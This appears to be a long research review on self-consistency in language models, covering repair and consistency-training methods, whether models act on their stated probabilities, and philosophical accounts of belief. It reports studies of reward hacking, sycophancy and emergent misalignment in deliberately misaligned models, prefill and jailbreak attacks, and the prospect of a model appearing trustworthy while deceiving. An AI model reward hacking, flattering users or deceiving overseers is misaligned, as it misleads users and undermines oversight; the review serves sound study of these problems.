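*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, a system that doesn't need hand-picked links. ConCoRD collects several candidate answers to each question. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, estimates the links between candidates, and a solver picks the best combination. Mitchell and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, by 5 percentage points on one benchmark. ConCoRD handles many more kinds of question than BeliefBank, but a mistake by the second model can now cause the system to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

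### Repair in newer models

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* introduces Consistency-Guided Decoding, which also uses entailment checks to find and repair contradictions without retraining the model. Across 17 models, the method raised set-level consistency by 6.6 percentage points on average and accuracy on single questions by 2.8 points. The largest gain in consistency was 19.7 points, for GPT-4o.

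The higher accuracy could explain most of the average gain in consistency if a set counts as consistent only when every answer in it is right. If errors are random and sets are of average size, raising accuracy from 83% to 85.8% would by itself raise the share of fully correct sets by about 7 percentage points (own calculation). If the answers only have to be compatible with each other, the two gains depend less on each other.

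Repairing contradictions doesn't always improve accuracy. Salla and colleagues use a solver to look for the smallest set of changes that removes a contradiction. Their method made sets of answers much more consistent, but they report only that it preserved accuracy on single questions.

A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose it answers yes to both a claim and its negation, so that one answer is right. If a program flips one of the answers at random, both will be right half the time and both wrong half the time. Consistency rises from 0% to 100%, while average accuracy stays at 50%. To improve accuracy, the program needs evidence about which answer is wrong, such as the model's confidence or links to other claims.

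### Why ordinary training allows contradictions

Repairing answers leaves the model unchanged, so it can produce the same contradictions again. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such failures persist because the usual training objectives score each answer alone, without comparing it to the answers to other questions. Supervised training maximizes the sum, over the training examples, of log p(y | x), the log probability of the target answer y to a question x. Reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward for the model's own answers to each question.

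Suppose two models each answer two pairs of questions, and each pair asks about a claim and its negation. One model gets one answer wrong in each pair, and the other gets both answers wrong in a single pair. They have the same accuracy, but the first contradicts itself twice and the second never does.

Pres and colleagues propose a general objective for two related questions, x₁ and x₂. The model answers them separately, giving y₁ and y₂, and training maximizes the average of

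φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂),

where φ could be 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. If a model says yes to "Is Oslo in Norway?" with probability 0.9 and to "Is Oslo outside Norway?" with probability 0.3, it contradicts itself with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, so the average score is −0.34. Developers can add this score to an ordinary objective, with a weight that determines how much consistency matters.

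In practice, researchers often use a simpler procedure in which they sample answers, discard those that fail a consistency check, and fine-tune the model on the rest. The general objective includes training a model to agree with itself across languages, but not training it to copy a Bayesian program, because the program supplies the right answers from outside the model.

### Matching clean and altered prompts

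Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to ignore misleading hints. The model first answers a clean prompt, such as "Which country is Oslo in?" It is then trained to give the same answer when the prompt includes a misleading hint, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Sweden, but which country is Oslo in?"

Activation consistency training (ACT), from Irpan and colleagues in 2025, uses the same prompt pairs but trains the model to match its internal activations instead of its answers. It reduces the squared difference between the two prompts' activations at every layer, while holding the clean prompt's activations fixed. Neither method needs labeled correct answers, but both rely on the clean prompt producing the better response.

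Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two more internal targets, the model's attention and the activity of its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. They tested all four methods on several problems, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

The sycophancy results are averages over five models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On the main test, where a lower score means that hints had less effect, matching attention scored 0.019 and matching MLP activity scored 0.19, both substantially better than BCT. ACT did best on another sycophancy test, with a score of 0.03.

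BCT worked much better on some other problems, including prefill attacks. In these attacks, someone writes the beginning of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", to get the model to continue with a harmful answer. After BCT, the attacks no longer made the models more likely to comply. The three internal methods got almost no training signal from this data, probably because a model reads from left to right, so words added after a question can't change its internal activity on the question itself.

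The internal methods also made one model worse at responding calmly when a user repeatedly rejected its answers, while BCT almost eliminated the problem. So making a model's internal activity more similar across two prompts doesn't guarantee that its behavior will improve.

Using BCT to train models only on jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, also reduced sycophancy. This suggests that a model can learn to ignore irrelevant framing more generally, though the tests cover only a few kinds of framing.

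### Learning from the majority answer

BCT requires knowing which prompt is clean, but when all the prompts are ordinary rewordings, none is an obvious standard. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) use a majority vote instead. They give a model 4 to 15 versions of each question, and if more than half produce the same answer, that answer becomes the target for every version. They leave questions without a majority out of the training.

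Training also pulls uncertain and dissenting answers toward the confident ones. Suppose a model gives "Norway" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three versions of a question. Swarm distillation, an earlier method, would pull all three toward 0.6, their average. The method of Hejabi and colleagues would pull the third toward 0.85, the average of the first two.

On 11 sets of questions with fixed answer options, the method raised agreement between versions by an average of 11.6 percentage points and F1 by an average of 8.9 points. Swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.4 points and raised F1 by 1.4 points. Most of the method's gain in F1 came from the majority vote, which alone raised F1 by 8.4 points.

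The benefits also carried over to other tasks. When the researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement rose in 64, so the models seem to have learned more than just the majority answers to particular questions.

### Implied facts and predictable labels

In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues proposed Deductive Closure Training, which applies the same idea to facts that follow from each other. If a model learns that a museum has closed for good, it should also deny that the museum opens on Sundays. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues say the method resembles one round of their general procedure. In that procedure, a model generates candidate answers, a filter selects consistent ones, and the model trains on those.

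Drawing the consequences of what a model learns can spread mistakes as well as knowledge. In the position paper's example, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. He was the first, and his son Taishō succeeded him. The false statement implies that Taishō was never emperor, so a model that drew its consequences would get that wrong too.

Internal Coherence Maximization, a 2025 method from Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that make each other as predictable as possible. Suppose 100 claims need to be labeled true or false. To score a proposed set of labels, one can show the model 99 labeled claims, measure the probability it assigns to the remaining label, and repeat this for every claim. The set with the highest total score can then serve as training data.

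Correct labels should score well if the model has learned the facts, because they follow a pattern it can recognize. Labels that follow another familiar pattern, such as marking a claim true whenever most people believe it, could also score well. If the model predicts both sets of labels equally well, the score can't be used to determine which set is correct.

### Matching descriptions to behavior

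In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models so that their self-descriptions and behavior match. A model describes how it handles a type of request and, in a separate conversation, responds to a request of that type. A judge scores how well the description predicts the response, and reinforcement learning then changes the description, the response or both.

To improve the descriptions, the method samples several, scores each against the model's most likely response, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. To improve the behavior, it does the same with several responses, scoring each against the model's most likely description.

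The researchers first tested this with 100 imaginary coins, whose chances of heads ranged from 10% to 90%. The model learned to imitate each coin's flips, but the researchers told it the chance of heads for only 50 of them. It could imitate the other 50 but was poor at stating their chances of heads. The researchers then trained it to make its stated chances match the flips it generated for 40 of these 50 coins, leaving 10 for testing.

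R² measures this match. It is 1 when the match is perfect and negative when the stated odds are worse than always giving the average. On the 40 coins, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65, and on the 10 test coins it rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true odds of all 90 other coins scored 0.62 on the test coins. The model therefore learned about as much from comparing its own statements with its own behavior as it would have from being given the true odds.

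The other experiment concerned rules for refusing requests. After the researchers trained the model's descriptions of its rules, it stated rules that let another model predict its refusals 92% of the time, up from 36%. When the researchers instead trained its behavior to match its rules, its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, and it did not refuse substantially more harmless ones.

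These results are a special case because a description of the model's behavior is true if it matches that behavior, so consistency and truth coincide. By contrast, two answers about Oslo can match each other and both be wrong. An accurate description also doesn't make the behavior good. For example, a model could correctly report that it refuses every request containing the word "bomb", including one from a history student.

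### When does agreement lead to the truth?

Consistency should improve accuracy when right answers agree with each other and wrong answers vary. Suppose a model answers 15 versions of a four-option question, is right 40% of the time, and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options. When more than half of its answers agree, the majority answer is right about 94% of the time. If all the errors fall on the same wrong option, the majority answer is right only about 21% of the time (own calculations for both figures, assuming the 15 answers are independent). Training on the majority answer would therefore help in the first case and hurt in the second, even though the model is equally accurate in both.

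Hejabi and colleagues rely on wrong answers varying across samples, and their gains in F1 suggest that this was usually true of their questions. But a model repeats self-consistent errors in every sample, so a majority vote would treat them as correct and make the model more confident in them.

The general objective has the same limitation. Let a be the probability that a model says yes to "Is Oslo in Norway?" and b the probability that it says yes to "Is Oslo outside Norway?" The probability of a contradiction is

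ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

This is zero at the truth, a = 1 and b = 0, but also at the falsehood, a = 0 and b = 1. If training reduces this quantity in small steps, a and b move toward the truth if a starts out larger than b, and toward the falsehood if b starts out larger (own calculation). For example, a model that starts at a = 0.9 and b = 0.8 ends up putting Oslo in Norway, while one that starts at a = 0.3 and b = 0.4 puts it somewhere else. Training for consistency alone therefore strengthens whichever claim the model already favored.

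A model can also become more consistent by giving the same answer to everything, as happened in one of the multilingual experiments. Pres and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their position paper and mention models that avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious.

### Training that entrenches bad behavior

If training for consistency strengthens existing tendencies, it may also strengthen harmful ones. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

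- **Reward hacking** is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- **Emergent misalignment** is broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad advice.
- **Spurious correlation** is relying on a misleading cue, such as linking any mention of a restaurant's ambiance to a particular rating.
- **Sycophancy** here means confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

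The sycophantic models had trained on conversations in which the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it. In the test, a user might suggest that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6.

Africa and Mani then applied seven consistency methods to these models and measured the misbehavior again, in 602 runs. Five of the methods train the model on new answers it writes. For example, one picks the most probable of three answers, and another has the model revise its own draft. The other two methods are BCT and ACT.

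They also derived a condition for when choosing among answers makes things worse. Suppose a method samples k answers, gives each a score s and keeps the one with the highest score. Let

η(s) = the probability that an answer with score s shows the bad behavior.

If η rises with s, the method increases the bad behavior, and a larger k strengthens the effect. If η falls as s rises, the method reduces the behavior. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are sycophantic and the method keeps the highest-scoring of three answers. It will keep a sycophantic one 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³) if sycophantic answers always score higher than the others, and 12.5% of the time (0.5³) if they always score lower.

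The table gives the share of runs in which each kind of misbehavior decreased. For BCT and ACT, it also gives the average change in the rate of misbehavior, in percentage points. The first column of results is calculated from the paper's totals.

| Misbehavior | Five answer-writing methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 53% | 95% (−48.5) | 100% (−55.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 64% | 95% (−17.5) | 95% (−17.2) |
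| Spurious correlation | 50% | 70% (−13.2) | 30% (+9.5) |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 35% (+10.0) | 10% (+18.8) |

BCT and ACT greatly reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but on average they increased sycophancy. The other five methods also made sycophancy worse in most runs. Overall, they reduced reward hacking about as often as they increased it, although two of them reduced it in about three quarters of their runs.

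Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is a coherent strategy. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. A small and a large model's answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This resembles the contrast between scattered and shared errors, but the evidence is indirect because they compared two models instead of one model's answers to different prompts.

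The condition on η explains few of these results. In most cases η was nearly flat, so the scores barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. In a test on reward hacking, methods that chose among several answers often did no better than when they had only one.

Africa and Mani therefore also trained models on their own most likely answers, without scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 percentage points on average and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points). Having the model revise its drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. They conclude that training on self-written text suppresses the less stable kinds of misbehavior and that selecting or revising answers adds to sycophancy, but they say a complete causal explanation is still missing.

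The increase in sycophancy was also concentrated in base models. Among Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones. This may help explain why Gautam and colleagues, who used instruction-tuned models, found that the same kind of training reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani also point to the choice of models to explain why their results differ from Irpan and colleagues'. Irpan's models usually gave good answers to clean prompts, whereas the deliberately sycophantic models often did not and so had no good answer to copy.

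Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy and other stable failures before consistency training begins. Developers should also test for harmful behavior afterward, at the intended scale of use, and shouldn't assume that choosing among more answers is safer. Estimating η beforehand can give a warning when η clearly rises with the score, but a flat curve doesn't show that training will be harmless.

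### The case for consistency training

Pres and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. They suggest combining it with ordinary training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or adding it afterward in a way that keeps the model close to its previous behavior. They also argue that judging whether two answers fit together is often easier than writing the right answer, so consistency can provide a training signal where no answer key exists.

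On safety, they argue that a model is easier to oversee if it describes its own behavior reliably. Deception would be harder to sustain if the model's answers had to fit together across many situations, and harder to hide if its actions had to match its explanations. They concede that consistent behavior and explanations don't guarantee honesty, since a model could learn a coherent policy of appearing trustworthy.

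The proposed safeguards also depend on what the ordinary training rewards. Keeping a model close to its previous behavior doesn't help if that behavior was sycophantic, and rewards based on human ratings can themselves encourage sycophancy. Verified answers are more useful. In the Oslo example, a model that leans toward the wrong answer only needs to learn that Oslo is in Norway. Once that raises a above b, training for consistency will correct its answer to the other question.

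## Do models act on the beliefs they state?

A model can give answers that agree with each other and still act as if it believed something else. Researchers can test for this when a model states a probability, because the probability implies which bets the model should take and which decisions it should make.

Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance of rain, and someone offers it a bet that gains two points if it rains and loses one point if it doesn't. The bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average, so a risk-neutral agent (one that cares only about the average result) should accept it. Such an agent should take any bet that gains r points or loses one if the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1), which is one third here.

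Declining the bet isn't always inconsistent, because an agent may dislike losing. But at 60%, its dislike of losing one point would have to be more than 1.5 times as strong as its desire to gain two (own calculation).

The same reasoning applies to declining to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was often informative, but that they kept answering even when wrong answers carried a heavy penalty. They would have lost much less by passing whenever their stated confidence was too low. The small Qwen2.5 models described earlier made the opposite mistake, often passing despite stating high confidence.

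### Bets, searches and challenges

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) compared seven models' confidence with their actions. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers began with a fair coin and a market that put the chance of heads at either 25% or 75%. At 25%, heads is underpriced, so betting everything on heads maximizes average winnings. Every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the underpriced side.

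The models did much worse on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Pal and colleagues first obtained each model's probability, then showed it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The models bet on the side their own probabilities favored in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet against their own probabilities in a majority of cases. Each model mostly chose the same sides when the researchers changed how it should value its winnings, so the bets weren't random.

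The market's probability is evidence that the models didn't have when they stated their own. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, sees a market probability of 40%, and lowers its estimate to 50%. It should bet less, but still on "yes", because 50% is above the market's figure. Deference to the market can therefore explain small bets better than bets on the wrong side.

Another possible explanation is that the models bet on the more likely outcome instead of the underpriced one. If a model gives an event a 30% chance and the market price implies 10%, "yes" is the better bet even though "no" is more likely. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

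In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and a search tool to use if unsure. There is no fixed level of confidence at which a model should search, so the researchers checked only whether each model searched more often when it was less confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, most models scored above zero but well short of 1. Mistral Small scored about zero when the researchers measured its confidence by what it stated.

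They also told models that their answers were wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the best at keeping answers they were confident in and giving up ones they were unsure of, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

A model's calibration did not reliably predict whether it acted on its confidence. The correlation between the two averaged 0.17 across the experiments, while the correlation between task accuracy and acting on confidence averaged 0.51. These estimates are rough because they come from only seven models. Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches the facts, so a model can be well calibrated and still ignore its confidence when it acts.

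Pal and colleagues consider two explanations plausible. Their methods may not have measured the beliefs that the models act on, or the models may have no fixed beliefs to measure.

### From observation to belief to action

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for the point at which the link between evidence and action breaks. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each choose A or B over many rounds, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate. The table gives invented payoffs for one round:

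| The model plays | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Average if the opponent plays A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 3.9 |

A model that believes the opponent plays A 70% of the time should choose A.

The researchers measured the model's beliefs by asking it directly and by training a simple classifier to extract the same information from its internal activity just before it acted. The classifier's estimates were more accurate than the model's stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. But they became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps of inference, and in long games they changed too little in response to new evidence.

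The models also made poor use of these estimates. In about 95% of the simple games, the best action given the internal estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Some of these shortfalls could be tiny, because a model that gives the right action a probability of 99% still earns slightly less, but the average loss was large. Llama's play captured 34.4% of the possible gain over random choice, while acting on its internal estimate would have captured about 97% (own calculation). Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern for stated beliefs.

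Part of the problem was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best action, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was best. The preference remained when the researchers listed B first.

The classifier learned from the true answers, so it shows what information a model contains, which may differ from what the model believes. A model may also act well without the belief researchers are looking for. In the version of the game where the opponent's type was hardest to read from Llama's internal activity, Llama chose the best action 94% of the time. It may have worked directly from the payoffs and the opponent's past moves.

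The prompts also told the models to reply with only a letter, so they could not write out a calculation. The newer GPT-5.4 mini showed little gap between belief and action in games with two actions, but the gap returned in games with three.

### Does the stated belief leave anything out?

To judge whether a model's bet is rational, researchers must assume something about the model's preferences. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that avoids this assumption. They ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease and, in a separate session, ask it for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model used to judge whether the patient is ill, then knowing the diagnosis as well should not help predict whether the patient is ill.

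Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, then diagnoses the disease in 40 of them:

| | Patients | Actually ill, if the probability is complete | Actually ill, if it leaves something out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with the disease | 40 | 12 (30%) | 18 (45%) |
| Not diagnosed | 60 | 18 (30%) | 12 (20%) |

In both cases, 30 of the 100 patients are ill, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But in the last column, its diagnoses distinguish between patients to whom it gave the same probability.

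The test applies to a broad class of nearly rational agents, which choose the probability qₐ of each action a to maximize

Σ qₐUₐ − C(q).

Uₐ is the average value of the action given the agent's belief, and C(q) is a penalty that allows for randomness or habit. The patient's details affect this formula only through the belief. So if the agent has the same belief about two patients, they must have the same chance of receiving any given diagnosis, and any difference between the diagnoses they receive is due to chance.

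The second condition is that as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward actions that are better for patients who are ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold, an agent of this kind that really held the stated beliefs could have produced the same data.

They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, though often by a small margin. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Only Llama clearly violated the second condition, on a task about children with fever.

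Random variation could explain some of these failures. If a model reasons differently in each session, its diagnosis acts as a second noisy reading of the same belief, and two noisy readings predict illness better than one. Passing the test wouldn't prove sincerity either, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass, as Yamin and colleagues note.

### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

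Smolin and Wilder (Wilder also worked on Yamin's test) allow for such noise by treating every answer as an imperfect measurement of one hidden belief. In the three settings introduced earlier, a model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

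Of the 16 prompts for each case, three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a range. The other 13 asked for decisions, and 12 of these formed matched sets of three, such as this one for kidney disease:

| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
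| Costs | Missing a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one |

A risk-neutral agent should act at the same probability in all three, one third. The other sets used 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted a single number z, between 0 and 1, to a model's answers about each case. They assumed that stated probabilities scatter around z and that the chance of a "yes" decision follows

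log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where each decision prompt has its own α and β, and β is positive. The ratio of α to β sets the point at which the model switches from "no" to "yes", and β sets how sharply it switches. For example, suppose two models both switch at one third, one with β = 4 and the other with β = 0.5. When z is 0.6, the first says yes 99% of the time and the second 63%. When z is 0.2, the figures are 6% and 41% (own calculations).

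They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each test case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases with the 80% to 95% accuracy reported earlier. A single stated probability did nearly as well as all the other answers together.

It matters that this formula is so restrictive, because a flexible enough one could fit almost any behavior. Adding a second hidden number, or letting the curves bend more freely, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The formula also worked for the best models on a framing or a setting that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting, but it did much worse there for weaker models.

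### When a bet changes the answer

Weaker models switched from "no" to "yes" at different probabilities depending on how the prompt framed the choice, and they often required a higher probability when it was framed as a bet. For example, a model might state a probability of 60% and decline a bet that gains two or loses one, yet agree to screen a patient when told that the threshold is one third, which is also the bet's break-even probability. If the model accepted the same bet at 80%, its decisions could still follow an orderly pattern. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even these models can have degrees of belief, but may not act on the numbers they state. Framing had little effect on the strongest models.

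Smolin and Wilder's formula lets each prompt have its own switching point, so a model can be predictable without following the stated odds. This helps to reconcile their results with those of Pal and colleagues, who required each bet to match the model's confidence. Smolin and Wilder also used newer models and told them to reason before every answer, whereas the researchers who studied strategic games asked for a single letter.

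### Whose belief is it?

Smolin and Wilder found that about half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for one case came from the reasoning it had just written. They had two models write five passages of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. Half of the variation would come from the reasoning if the average answer varied as much from one passage to the next as individual answers did after the same passage.

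In a second experiment, they sent all 16 prompts after each passage. Answers given after one passage usually helped predict answers given after another, which suggests that much of the belief is stored in the weights. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage. A probability stated in one conversation is therefore an imperfect guide to what the model will do in another. Asking for the probability in the same conversation as the decision might give a better prediction, but the question could itself change the decision. Yamin and colleagues note that this can happen with people.

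### What prediction can't show

A hidden number z can predict a model's answers without being a well-informed belief. A model that judged kidney disease by age alone would fit the formula well, because one number per patient would explain all its answers. The method also doesn't find anything inside the model that corresponds to z. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the model has beliefs, though interpretationists, who attribute beliefs according to how well they predict actions, would find the results more persuasive.

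Each case also involved only one yes-or-no unknown and one decision, with no later consequences. An agent that spends hours on a task has to act on many connected beliefs and revise them as it learns the results of its actions. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a model's stated beliefs would predict its behavior in such tasks.

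## Does inconsistency show that models have no beliefs?

Smolin and Wilder note that contradictory answers cast doubt on whether models are rational enough to have beliefs. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Anything that has beliefs must be coherent to a certain degree.
2. Language models are not coherent to that degree.
3. So language models have no beliefs.

"Belief" has to mean more here than a disposition to assert a claim, because a model that always says Oslo is in Norway has that disposition by definition. The question is whether models have something closer to human belief.

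The conclusion also follows only if both premises refer to the same degree of coherence. If that degree is perfect coherence, models lack it, but so do all humans. If it is something less, the first premise is more plausible, but the second has to be tested and may be true of some models and false of others.

### Why belief might require coherence

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a belief gets its content from its place among other beliefs. Someone who says the earth is flat but denies that it is large, solid or inhabited may not be thinking about the earth at all. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Davidson concluded that isolated "beliefs" that don't fit together are not really beliefs.

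Dennett's reason concerns how we predict what people will do. We work out what they ought to believe and want in their situation, then assume they will act sensibly. This fails if someone believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed, because we can't predict whether they will go. In one of Dennett's examples, a boy sells lemonade for 12 cents, takes a quarter and gives back 11 cents instead of 13. He might believe that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a dime is worth 12 cents, or that he handed over the right coins. Dennett thought there may be no fact about which false belief the boy had.

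The boy still has many beliefs about lemonade and money, so neither reason supports requiring perfect consistency. Davidson himself later suggested that a mind can have partly separate divisions, to explain how people can be irrational.

### How coherent do believers have to be?

Christopher Cherniak proposed a lower standard in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A believer has to remove some of the contradictions among its beliefs and draw some of the useful conclusions, but not all of them, because nobody could do that. Even a machine that could check one combination of truth values in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe to check every combination for 138 independent claims.

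Most consistency tests count contradictions but don't check whether the model would correct them, which is what matters by Cherniak's standard. The BeliefBank model corrected some of its errors when its prompt included relevant earlier answers.

It can be reasonable to hold beliefs that contradict each other. In the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965, an author believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain errors. Suppose the book makes 200 unrelated claims and she is 99% sure of each. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so she should be about 87% sure that at least one is false. Her 201 beliefs can't all be true, yet her credences are coherent. To remove the contradiction, she would have to deny an error that probably exists or stop believing a claim that is almost certainly true. A chatbot that answers 200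 questions and then says it has probably made a mistake is in the same position.

The paradox doesn't excuse small contradictions. If k claims can't all be true, at most k − 1 of them are true in any possible situation, so coherent credences in them can add up to at most k − 1. This limits how confident a coherent believer can be:

| Number of claims that can't all be true | Highest possible average credence |
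|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
| 201 | 0.995 |

Someone can reasonably be nearly certain of each of 201 claims that can't all be true, but not of both "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is outside Norway". Consistency tests for language models mostly use small sets of claims, where uncertainty does much less to justify inconsistency.

People do hold small sets of incompatible beliefs, however. The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained this by supposing that his beliefs were divided into fragments, that each fragment was consistent, and that different fragments guided him on different occasions.

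Robert Stalnaker used the idea of fragmented belief in *Inquiry* (1984) to explain why people miss consequences of what they believe. A person may hold two premises in different fragments until something brings them together. Andy Egan argued in 2008 that fragmentation can be useful because, if people automatically believe much of what they see, keeping a new belief apart from the rest limits the damage when it is false. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe people by the information they can access for each purpose. For example, most English speakers struggle to name a word that ends in "mt" but can confirm at once that "dreamt" does.

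Fragmentation can explain away any inconsistency, because any set of contradictory answers can be divided into consistent groups. The idea is informative only if something predicts which fragment will be active. A model that always puts Oslo in Norway when asked in English and in Sweden when asked in Hungarian fits the idea well. If a model's answer changes with every small change of wording, each fragment covers a single prompt and doesn't help predict the answers to others.

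Schwitzgebel questions whether a person must either have a belief or lack it. One of his examples is slowly forgetting the surname of someone he knew at college. At some stage he can't recall it but would recognize it in a list. On his view, believing something means having enough of a cluster of dispositions, such as asserting it, acting on it and being surprised if it turns out to be false. Someone with only some of these dispositions is in between believing and not believing, and the question of whether they believe it has no yes-or-no answer.

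Calling a case "in between" need not be evasive, because we can say which dispositions the model has and which it lacks, and that is often more useful than a verdict. A harder problem is that Schwitzgebel's cluster includes conscious experiences, such as feeling surprised, which tests of a model's answers can't detect.

### Which failures count most?

Inconsistencies are stronger evidence against belief when no stable belief could explain the answers.

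Of the different kinds of inconsistency, recalling a fact in only one direction is the weakest evidence that models have no beliefs. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother, but can't name her son when given her name, has failed to recall the fact without denying it. Similarly, an English speaker who knows the word "dreamt" may not think of it when asked for a word that ends in "mt".

Errors on stacked negations are also weak evidence that models lack beliefs, because the model may have misread the sentence. Reasoning fixed most of GPT-5.4's errors on these sentences, probably because the extra steps helped it keep track of the negations. It seems unlikely that reasoning changed its beliefs about cats and mammals.

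Giving way to pushback is more serious, though it mainly counts against strong belief. Hofweber and colleagues say that a stronger belief should be harder to give up. If a model assigns 99% to "yes" and then drops its answer because a user says "I don't think that's right", the 99% lacks the stability that a high credence should have. The model could still have a weak belief, or it could have kept its belief and just said what the user wanted to hear.

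The strongest evidence against belief comes from answers that depend only on the wording of the question. If a model says yes when the options are labelled with letters and no when they are labelled with numbers, no belief about the subject can explain both replies. But even this is evidence only about the particular claim being tested. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the prompt affected Gemma-2's results far more often on graduate-level science questions than on school science questions. The model may have no settled view on many of the graduate-level questions and still have beliefs about most of the school ones.

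Showing that a model has no beliefs at all would require finding such failures across nearly everything it says. Failures that widespread are plausible for some small or old models, but not for the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested. A single hidden number could largely predict those models' answers to 16 prompts.

### Belief as an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model. A bet can reveal what people believe because they want to win money, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can inspect and change a model's internal activity far more easily than a person's. They often inspect it with a probe, a small program meant to detect whether the model represents a sentence as true.

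Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling such an internal state a belief:

| Requirement | What the state has to do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | match the truth on subjects the model should know | it marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | fit together across rewordings, negations and combinations of claims | it marks a claim and its negation as true |
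| Uniformity | have the same form across subjects | a probe works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | influence the output as a belief would | changing the state has no effect on the answers |

They explain "use" with the example of a model that recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers change the model's internal representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" from true to false, the model should recommend something else.

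All four requirements come in degrees, so an inconsistent answer makes a state less belief-like but doesn't rule out belief. Coherence isn't enough for belief, because a probe might have found another property that is just as coherent as truth, such as whether most Westerners believe a sentence. Accuracy on common facts isn't enough either. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann examined a probe that was right more than 80% of the time on such facts. Its accuracy fell to 40–60% once they added negated sentences, so it had not found a general representation of truth.

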